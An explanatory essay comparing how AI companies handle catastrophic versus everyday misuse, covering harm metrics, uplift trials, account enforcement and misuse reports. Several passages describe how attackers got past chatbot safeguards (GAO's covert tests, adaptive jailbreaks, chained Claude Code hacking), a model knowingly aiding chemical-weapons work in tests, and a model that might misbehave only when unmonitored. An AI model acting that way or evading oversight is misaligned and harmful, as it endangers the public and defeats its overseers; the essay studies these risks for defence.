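Thirteen months later, on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include election interference. The other three risks have three tiers each, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI still argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand. Legal requirements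 seem to have put manipulation back on a list without changing much about who handles it or how.

### One company, two sets of rules

The two regimes at OpenAI differ in more than the harms they cover:

| | Frontier safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide | Automated systems and reviewers, usually one account at a time |
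| Main evidence | Tests of what the model can do, before release | What a user asked for and did, usually afterwards |
| What OpenAI publishes | Test results, reasons for release and, for High models, the safeguards, with some details withheld | Selected cases and general reports |
| Outside law | California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice | Mostly general law, including criminal law and victims' lawsuits |

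The division is less tidy in practice, because OpenAI also tests for everyday harms before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the Critical finding alongside tests on violence, self-harm and the protection of teenagers. OpenAI took the hardest examples from real use, and Astra did as well as its predecessor or better. But a model that wrote threats too readily would not cross any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. On enforcement, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report from October 30, 2026.

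The framework also depends on the people who enforce the usage policy, because monitoring users is one of its safeguards against weapons. According to the complaint in the California stalking case, one reviewer overruled the automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the complaint is right, a single reviewer could decide whether a user flagged for such activity kept his access, even though a committee of senior staff judges whether a model could help to kill thousands of people.

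### Can anyone check the boundary?

A boundary based on severity requires estimating the damage from events that have not happened, and the company making the estimate has a product to sell. The threshold can vary widely. The Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 100 people and injured few others would be severe under the second framework but not the first.

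Whether a risk belongs in this class also depends on more than its severity. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list in 2025, although a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. It said that it cannot study the subject fully because much of the relevant information is classified, and that materials such as plutonium are hard to get. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. Anthropic included nuclear weapons in its level 3 protections.

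It is just as hard to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, calls the standard for High models "super vague", because OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk but it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune reported. He objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. However, the framework covers a decision to let customers fine-tune a model if that changes the risk enough to make earlier reports out of date.

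Defenders can answer that a company does not need a precise estimate if it errs on the side of caution. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Such caution has a drawback, since OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work at first. Outside testers can also check a company's conclusions, though OpenAI promises to use them only when they are available and it decides that a release warrants outside testing.

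This answers much of the objection for biology and hacking, but less of it for persuasion, because a company cannot apply a threshold cautiously if it has not set one.

### When smaller harms add up

If ten million people each lost $20,000 to fraud, the total would be $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But fraud is old and often reversible, so it would probably fail the other criteria. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, but it applies to losses from "a single incident", so fifty thousand separate frauds of $20,000 would not qualify even though they total $1 billion.

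The best reply is that these losses arrive one at a time, so a company can study the first thousand frauds and prevent many of the rest. It cannot do that with a pandemic. Tests before release would also reveal little about how many people will commit fraud. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to handle the two kinds of harm by different methods, even when their totals are similar.

It does not show that the smaller harms deserve fewer staff or less attention from senior management. The reply also assumes that somebody reads the cases and adds them up, but the Pulitzer Center described an OpenAI team too small to keep up with the disturbing chats it had to review. A company could borrow from its frontier framework by setting a limit in advance on estimated fraud losses, or on the number of people harassed, and promising stronger safeguards once the total passed that limit. Many small harms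 could then trigger a decision at the top of the company, as one very dangerous capability already does.

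## What counts as harm and how it is measured

A company that wanted to limit fraud losses, or the number of people its users harass, would first have to decide what to count. Trust and safety teams and people who worry about catastrophic misuse disagree about priorities partly because they rely on different measures. Four of these matter most:

- Prevalence is the number of rule-breaking items on a service divided by the number of all items, or the views of rule-breaking items divided by all views.
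- User-reported harm is the share of people in a survey who say they had a certain bad experience within a certain period.
- The harmful-answer rate is the number of harmful answers a model gives to a fixed set of test requests, divided by the number of requests.
- Uplift is how well people do a task with the model minus how well similar people do it without the model, in a controlled trial. Researchers often report it as a ratio instead.

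### Five thousand threats and two weapons

The measures can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a week, including 50,000 for help with harassment and 20 for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. If safeguards stop 90% of each kind, the chatbot still helps with 5,000 harassment requests and 2 weapon requests.

Successful harassment requests make up 0.005% of the week's traffic and successful weapons requests 0.000002%, so harassment ranks far higher by prevalence. The two rank about equally by harmful-answer rate, because the safeguards would fail on about ten requests of each kind in a test set containing 100 typical requests of each.

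Let *h* be the average harm from one harassment success and *w* the average harm from one weapons success. The total weekly harm is 5,000*h* from harassment and 2*w* from weapons, so weapons do more harm only if *w* is more than 2,500 times *h*. Two people can agree on every count in this example and on how well the safeguards work, and still disagree about which problem is bigger because they disagree about the ratio of *w* to *h*.

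The ratio is very hard to estimate. Most people who get a dangerous answer will never build a weapon, so *w* is the chance that an answer leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, multiplied by the harm of that attack. Suppose an attack would do 100 million times as much harm as one harassment success. If one answer in 10,000 leads to an attack, the ratio is 10,000, and weapons do four times as much harm as harassment. If one answer in a million leads to an attack, the ratio is 100, and harassment does 25 times as much harm as weapons. Nobody has seen enough attacks of this kind to know which chance is closer.

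Someone who finds the two estimates equally plausible might average the ratios, which gives 5,050. Weapons then come first, even though there is an even chance that harassment is by far the larger problem. Averaging is sensible if both estimates deserve to be taken seriously. But the result depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so anyone can raise it by proposing a worse scenario. A trust and safety manager with thousands of new cases every week has some reason to distrust the method.

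The harm from harassment is also uncertain, because some women ignore the messages while others move house. Many harassers could also have written their own threats. If nine in ten would have sent something just as frightening without the chatbot, the chatbot is responsible for only 500 of the 5,000 cases, and the break-even ratio falls to 250. A fair comparison subtracts what people could have done anyway from both totals.

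Even an agreed ranking of harms would not settle how to spend money. Suppose the same budget could prevent either half of the remaining harassment successes or one weapons success every ten weeks. The weapons work would be better only if one weapons success did more than 25,000 times as much harm as one harassment success.

### What the rules miss

Social platforms have good reason to measure prevalence by views. Content causes harm by being seen, and a few posts can spread very widely while others reach nobody (Facebook, 2019). If ten posts in 10,000 break a rule, prevalence by items is 0.1%. But if those ten posts get 50,000 of the site's million views, prevalence by views is 5%.

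The result also depends on whether one measures search results or feeds. *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content* (Resnick, Wu and Park, 2023) examined a measure from the company TrustLab, the proportion of harmful results in a set of simulated user searches. This measure indicates how easily someone searching for harmful content would find it, which may be quite different from how often it appears in an ordinary person's feed.

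Neither version suits a chatbot well, because the man's frightening messages do their harm after they leave the chat. A company can count conversations that break its rules, but a single insult and a month of threats would each count as one conversation.

Ravi Iyer's complaint that Meta's definitions missed many harms applies equally to any count of violations. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, he gave the example of one user telling another "nice sweater". The comment breaks no rule, and a moderator who doesn't know the history between the two can't tell whether it is a compliment or part of a bullying campaign. Iyer would instead ask people whether someone has bullied them. He admits their answers are imperfect but thinks they come much closer to the truth than counts of violations. The answers also let regulators compare platforms and ask why one has twice as much of a problem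 as another.

Iyer credited this argument to Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering manager. In written testimony to the US Senate, Bejar (2023) accused Meta of continuing to "publicly misrepresent the level and frequency of harm" that users experience, especially children. Instagram (2024), an internal presentation that became a court exhibit, describes a survey by Meta's own researchers from the summer of 2021. An existing survey concentrated on experiences that broke Instagram's policies, so the researchers built theirs around a wider list of bad experiences, drawn from all the channels through which users contacted the company.

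The two kinds of measure can give very different results. Twitter once said that more than 99% of the content its users saw was "healthy". *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, by the team behind a regular survey of American adults, responded with its own figures. Over four weeks, 23% of Twitter users reported seeing content they thought could increase hate, fear or anger between groups, and 17% reported seeing content they thought could increase the risk of violence.

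Both claims could be true, because Twitter counted posts while the survey team counted people. A person who sees 1,000 posts in four weeks, 99.5% of them healthy, still sees five that are not. The survey team also guessed that Twitter counted anything within its rules as healthy, which would mean the two were using different definitions of harm.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, because people may call almost anything harmful. The Twitter users' examples included posts that glorified violence, but also "constant arguing between people" and the fuss over a beer company's support for gay pride. The survey team did not want Twitter to remove most of this, and wrote that people should be free to be mean and angry. Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026) found that 52% of 1,000 American adults said they at least sometimes came across "unwanted or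 emotionally harmful material" in short videos. The question combines videos that upset people with videos they merely didn't want, so the figure is a poor estimate of harm.

Motyl and Allen argue in *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* that independent surveys are valuable but insufficient, because they are disconnected from how harmful experiences occur. If a survey finds that more people feel bullied this year, researchers still need the platform's data to tell whether a new ranking system caused the increase.

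Surveys are harder to use for measuring harm from chatbots than harm on social networks. A social network can survey the people its users harass, because many of them are users too. But someone who receives harassing messages written with a chatbot may never have used the chatbot. A survey of the whole population might reach them, but they would probably not know that a model had written the messages. And no survey can estimate the harm from a biological attack that has not happened, so relying on surveys will always give more weight to harms that are already common.

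### Marking a model's answers

AI developers can test a model without waiting for it to harm someone. OpenAI uses a program to grade a model's answers to a standard set of requests and a harder set. One score is the share of answers that are not unsafe, and the other is the share of harmless requests that the model agrees to answer. The second score is needed because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first.

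Such tests can show whether a new model is better than an old one on the same requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra gave safer answers without more unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses while needlessly refusing fewer requests than most recent models.

But the scores share the fault that Iyer found in Meta's numbers. OpenAI's grader checks answers against OpenAI's own policies, so an answer that hurts someone in a way the policies overlook counts as safe. The score also depends on the mix of requests, so a test full of difficult cases will show a worse rate than users encounter, and a test of easy cases will show a better one. Unless the developer weights failures by severity, a slightly cruel joke counts as much as a usable recipe for nerve gas.

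A fixed test works fairly well for comparing two versions of a model, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to assign more staff to harassment or to weapons. It also doesn't show whether an answer gave the user anything they couldn't have found with a search engine.

### Putting novices in a laboratory

Uplift trials are meant to answer that last question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI improves people's performance, which the evidence does not always support. The largest published trial in a biology laboratory is one example where it does not.

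METR (2026) recalls that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear, though, whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main test was to complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

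Four people with access to the models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without access (6.6%). The uplift was about −1.4 percentage points as a difference and 0.79 as a ratio, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is wide enough that the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

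Other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because beginners learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading instructions.

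AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult written and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With language models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

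The two trials used several of the same models, yet one found a large, clear effect and the other a small, uncertain one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing written, computer-based and laboratory estimates directly, because they measure different abilities, all of which a person would need to make a weapon. The laboratory trial is more informative about whether a beginner could carry out the work, and the screen-based trial about whether a beginner could plan it.

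An Amazon-led study also examined planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used a model Amazon had not yet released, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which method each participant had used.

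To count as material, uplift had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who used it to revise. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard, and the uplift for biological weapons was the smallest. The company then trained the model not to give the kinds of help found in the first test and updated its content filter. In a second test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

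Trials with skilled participants are usually much smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. The group with the model did significantly better, but still averaged 4.3 errors serious enough to ruin the procedure. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic relied mostly on experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its uplift 0.

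Some trials compare a new model with an existing one instead of with having no AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares ten novices using Beam with ten using Kimi K3. This helps a developer judge whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models people already have. The report also concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison between two models can't establish that on its own.

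The laboratory trial is the best evidence that a chatbot could not give most beginners a virologist's skills in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the more capable models of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's assessments show that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, including capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

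In the invented example, these findings help estimate the chance that a dangerous answer leads to an attack, and newer models probably raise that chance. But even a perfect trial would supply only part of the estimate. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, and did not ask them to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. A trial also can't show how many people want to attack anyone. So better trials should narrow the range of plausible ratios, but they are unlikely to make everyone agree on whether the ratio is above or below 2,500.

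### Three hard cases

All of these measures require someone to decide what to count. Social platforms usually start from types of content, and OpenAI's moderation classifier does the same, with labels such as sexual content, hate and harassment. AI risk researchers usually start from ways AI could cause harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Stamos calls the most comprehensive collection of such lists, sorts more than 700 risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety.

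Three requests that seem fairly ordinary are hard to place in one or both. The placements below are judgements that other people might dispute.

| Request | Content labels | MIT domains |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive political essay | None, unless it contains something like hate or threats | Misinformation if it is false; malicious actors if it is part of a disinformation campaign |
| Sexual role-play by an adult | Sexual content | Possibly toxicity; human-computer interaction if the user becomes dependent on the chatbot |
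| A virology question from a student | None of the main labels | Malicious actors, but only if the student intends harm |

Content labels describe a text but not how people use it. An honest campaigner might publish a persuasive essay under her own name, while a propagandist posts a thousand versions of it from fake accounts. The text could be identical, and neither copy would get a label. The MIT domains distinguish the two cases, but a moderator who sees only the essay and doesn't know about the fake accounts can't tell which domain applies. A true and persuasive essay by an honest author may not belong in any of the domains, although some people would still worry about a machine that could write one for every voter.

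The content label is easy to apply to the role-play but does not identify any harm. A companion app for adults and a homework helper could both label the role-play correctly and still make opposite decisions about whether to allow it. The label also can't show that a user now talks to the chatbot for six hours a day and has stopped seeing friends, a danger the MIT list includes under human-computer interaction. But the list has no natural place for a rule that exists because a company doesn't want sexual material on its service, whether or not the material would hurt anyone. Many platform rules are of this kind, so a company that reports how often users break them is not necessarily measuring harm.

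The virology question is harmless as text. Its danger depends on who is asking and how much the answer would add to what that person already knows, and neither list measures how much an answer adds. Under the content categories, a question about how vaccines work and a request for help with a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus may both go unlabelled. The MIT list could put the second under malicious actors if the person meant harm, but the system has to respond before that intent is clear.

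Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answer them instead. In August 2026 the company retrained its classifier, which reduced the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 should now answer most classroom questions itself, but Opus 5 still handles requests that the classifier treats as dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes), including those about virology.

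Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A student whose legitimate question is treated as a risk gets a weaker answer, and a scientist may lose weeks of work. Developers can count such cases as unnecessary refusals, but neither list has a heading for the harm of withholding help.

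## Who the adversary is and where to stop them

A student and someone planning to harm people can send a chatbot the same virology question. To stop only the person planning harm, a developer has to know something about who is asking. Trust and safety teams usually start by examining the user, while researchers who test a model's defences usually start with the question. Alignment researchers also worry that the model itself could be an adversary.

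### Three adversaries

The platform abuser is a person or group with a motive and a budget. The romance scammers in Cambodia had accounts, advertising money and accomplices with different jobs, and when a service closed one account they could open another. The best-funded abusers are very hard to discourage. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) quotes Clint Watts, who calls them "Advanced Persistent Manipulators" and warns that closing their accounts will not stop them. Ordinary criminals may be easier to deter, because they want money and will leave a service that costs them more than they earn from it.

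The attacker in machine learning research is much simpler. Researchers typically take a set of forbidden requests, try to get them past a model's defences, and report the share that succeed. This lets them compare two defences fairly, but it leaves out most of what an investigator would use to catch a real person, such as their bank account and friends. It also leaves out the work that a real person still has to do after getting an answer.

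When the adversary is the model, it can cause harm without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses sabotage by the company's own models as a separate threat. It concludes that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, though it found limited misalignment in some contexts. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company called the risk from models acting largely without malicious instructions low but not negligible. The company also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer. Such help involves two adversaries, a person who wants the weapon and a model that goes along with it.

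Account bans do nothing against a misaligned model, because it has no account and already runs on the company's machines. Refusal training is not much better, because it works only if the model learned what its developer meant to teach. A company worried that its own model is misaligned needs controls that the model cannot influence, such as a separate monitor and strict limits on what the model can access.

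### Actor, behaviour and content

François, who worked at the network analysis firm Graphika, wrote about disinformation on social media, but her scheme is useful for most kinds of abuse. She separated three things that a company can judge:

- The actor is whoever runs a campaign knowingly and hides their identity.
- The behaviour is the set of techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts or paid engagement.
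- The content is what the posts say or show.

The distinction matters because each task calls for different specialists. Finding actors is close to cybersecurity, finding deceptive behaviour resembles spam detection, and judging content is the moderator's job. In March 2019, for example, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines that used fake identities to work together, saying it had acted "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". Facebook had not needed to judge the posts, which later analysis found included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs.

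Platforms had learned that content was easy to disguise. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes how people misspelled slurs, hid text in images and changed their code words every week. Patterns of behaviour were more reliable signals. A misinformation classifier could rely mostly on how fast and by what route a post spread, and very little on its content. Platforms could also defend this approach more easily in public, because they could object to how people were saying something rather than to what they said.

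The shift was therefore mostly from content to behaviour. François found that the big companies' rules clearly converged only on deceptive behaviour. Judging actors was slower and more political. In 2019 no major platform's terms explicitly banned governments from running covert influence campaigns. When Twitter stopped state-controlled media from buying adverts that August, it had to decide which publicly funded broadcasters were independent. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed a fourth element, distribution.

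Chatbots undo some of this progress. Most conversations have one user and one model, so there is no resharing to measure or crowd of accounts boosting the same post. The essay on content moderation concludes that a chatbot company is left "far more than before, with the content itself", though it can still look for patterns across accounts.

A man who wants to frighten his former partner might ask a chatbot to write "I'll be outside your office at six on Friday." The content proves very little, because a husband collecting his wife could send the same message. His behaviour is more revealing if he asks for forty versions in one evening, each colder than the last. If a court has ordered him to stay away from her, knowing who he is settles the matter, but the chatbot company probably doesn't know about the order.

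### Two hundred attempts

A small calculation shows what a robust model and account bans each contribute. Suppose again that a model and its filters block 99% of attempts to get a forbidden answer, but that one attacker makes all the attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of a success before the ban falls to 1 − 0.99^5, about 5%. But an attacker with 40 accounts gets 200 attempts, which brings the chance back to 87%.

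More generally, if *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *k* the number of attempts allowed per account and *m* the number of accounts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*km*).

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *p* × *k* × *m*. Making the model ten times harder to fool is therefore worth about as much as cutting the attacker's accounts to a tenth:

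| | 40 accounts | 4 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Model blocks 99% of attempts | 87% | 18% |
| Model blocks 99.9% of attempts | 18% | 2% |

Neither defence can replace the other, because robustness forces the attacker to make more attempts, while enforcement makes it harder to keep trying. If the model blocked only half of all attempts, the attacker would have a 97% chance of success before the first ban. If it blocked 99.9% but the company never banned anyone, the attacker would again have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 attempts.

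The cost of an attack depends on how many accounts it takes and the price of each. If each account has a 5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 20 on average to succeed once. At $10 per account, the attack costs about $200, which might deter a bored teenager but would not deter an intelligence service.

The five-attempt rule can also penalize honest people. If the filters block one in a thousand harmless requests, someone who sends 5,000 of them a year will be blocked five times on average. A sensible company would count only blocks that come close together, or have someone review the account before closing it.

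### Why attempts are not independent

People learn from a refusal and try something better, so a tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The 99% figure may also be an average over very different prompts. Suppose one disguise in a hundred always works and the others never do. Repeating a bad one 200 times achieves nothing, but whoever finds the good one can succeed with the first message from every account and tell other people about it. The ban counts only blocked attempts, so it never affects them. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4 partly because once one person finds one, others can use it too.

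Accounts are not independent either. Forty accounts may share a payment card, a device or a writing style, and a company that notices this can close them all together, which would cut *m* from 40 to 1. The company could also make new accounts harder to open. OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations when it acted against scam centres in the Cambodian city of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

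A separate classifier can catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, but a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may well hide it from the classifier too. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, 8.5% of forbidden hacking requests got past GPT-6 Astra's refusals. If a classifier missed a tenth of those, fewer than 1% of the forbidden requests would get through both layers, but if it missed half, more than 4% would.

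Failures are least independent when the model is the adversary, because every copy has the same parameters and therefore the same hidden faults. If a model could tell when nobody was monitoring it, it might misbehave only then, so a good record over thousands of tests would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### Whom the companies caught

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned, which show what real attackers are like. The best-known case of 2025 was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary security-testing software and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People chose the general direction and controlled the final theft of data, while the model did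 much of the work in between and selected what to examine next on its own.

Anthropic scores such actors from 0 to 100 for risk, and this one got 100. Yet it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors did. The attackers stood out for how they had arranged for the model to carry out one step after another. A filter that checked each request separately could easily have missed this arrangement.

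Guru and colleagues went on to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigation had identified the accounts. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, but those 54 had unusually high risk scores. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

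Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts that had left enough detail to analyse, so careless hackers may be overrepresented. Nobody compared these hackers with similar ones who had no model, so the score doesn't measure uplift as the laboratory trials do. It also depends partly on Claude's grading of each user's skill and on the company's classifiers. Still, skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), so a company that watches mainly for experts would overlook many dangerous users.

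A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that account enforcement is even harder. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI access keys from companies they had broken into. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking who had opened the account would have found nothing wrong.

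Three weeks is a long time compared with how long these attacks take. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, notes that some break-ins took two to three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case it described and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, which may protect later victims. But a ban does not help a company whose customer records were stolen before the investigation ended.

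Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and noted that both have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason it found none, but criminals may also have got what they needed from the cheaper models.

OpenAI's reports cover more propaganda and fraud, and the signs of misuse often appear outside the chat. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces the inquiry from AI-generated social media posts to a website full of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. The audiences seem to have been small.

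OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published two months later, describes one Russian campaign and one Iranian. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under invented names. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators disguised their location. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it.

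A model cannot sensibly refuse to help with an office report, so better refusals would have made little difference to this campaign. The reports mattered to OpenAI because of who was writing them. Fraud is often similar, since a polite letter from a law firm is harmful only if the firm does not exist. According to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), other users posed as law firms and American officials and combined ChatGPT with social media accounts and other tools.

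The model's usefulness therefore varied a great deal. It did work for hackers that would once have required a team, but it gave some propagandists little more than clerical help. None of these reports gives the most important number for the calculation, which is how many accounts a determined person can use before the company notices. OpenAI and Anthropic know how many accounts they have closed, but they don't know how many abusive accounts they missed.

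### How well the defences hold

Developers' own figures suggest that safeguards often block less than 99% of attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that a skilled attacker with ten tries had even odds of success. If the tries were independent, that would mean a success rate of nearly 7% per try. An attacker banned after five blocked attempts would then have a 29% chance of success with each account, and a 50% chance with two. Newer models are probably harder to fool, as Astra's results suggest.

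Published defences have done badly against attackers who study them. Stamos tells students that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks in 2025. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A defence that looks strong against a fixed list of old attacks may therefore be weak against a person who can see how it works and try again. But these laboratory attackers did not risk losing their accounts. A commercial service can also combine several defences, keep some details secret and change them after an attack.

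The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring for *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Its staff tested the complete services that ordinary customers use. They randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four produced information that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

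Each service refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO's staff got past these safeguards with techniques GAO described as common. They then checked the results by consulting experts, doing research and watching possible targets, but did not carry out any attacks. The information was not new, but GAO said the services had assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

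*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes more of the method. The prompts the investigators had prepared in advance failed on all four services, and only later ones succeeded. Attempts stop being independent in this way when a person learns from earlier ones. One company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had ended. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three fell short of its current policies.

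Three in 325 is a failure rate of just under 1%, very close to the invented figure in the calculation. The comparison is loose, because not every request was forbidden and OpenAI was judging its own product. Still, it shows how a service can do well on individual answers and badly on a whole conversation, since someone planning an attack may need only a few useful answers.

GAO ran only one test on each service, so the tests don't give a success rate, and it did not reveal which results came from which company. It also did not have a second group try to write the same plans with only a search engine, so the tests don't measure uplift. The companies have changed their products since the spring. But the tests are strong evidence that people without inside access could get past the safeguards of all four services, and that account enforcement was too slow to stop them. GAO had noted in earlier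 work that developers mainly have incentives to improve performance rather than to protect against malicious use.

GAO could test the models' refusals from outside, as anyone with a subscription can, but not the companies' enforcement. Outsiders mostly have to take a company's word on whether it catches repeat offenders. Two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. François had seen the same problem on social networks, where only the platform could see most of the evidence about actors and behaviour.

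### What each approach needs

To enforce its rules against accounts, a company needs some idea of who each user is. It also needs logs, because it cannot count five blocked attempts or connect forty accounts without records. A person or program must also read private conversations, since five blocked attempts could come from a stalker or a crime novelist. Human review of violent chats and the decision to call the police create further difficulties.

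Strict identity checks are also less useful than they seem. François warned that banning anonymity would silence vulnerable people while doing little to stop well-funded manipulators. The woman in the example might want to ask a chatbot, without giving her name, how to get a restraining order. Strict checks may drive her away without stopping serious offenders, since the Russian operators disguised their location and the ShinyHunters affiliates used someone else's key.

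A company can use a person's identity to grant access as well as to remove it. Anthropic now automatically blocks some hacking requests on its most capable models, whoever sends them. Its verification programme lets security professionals continue work that both attackers and defenders do. The filter can then be stricter, because honest users have another way to get the work done.

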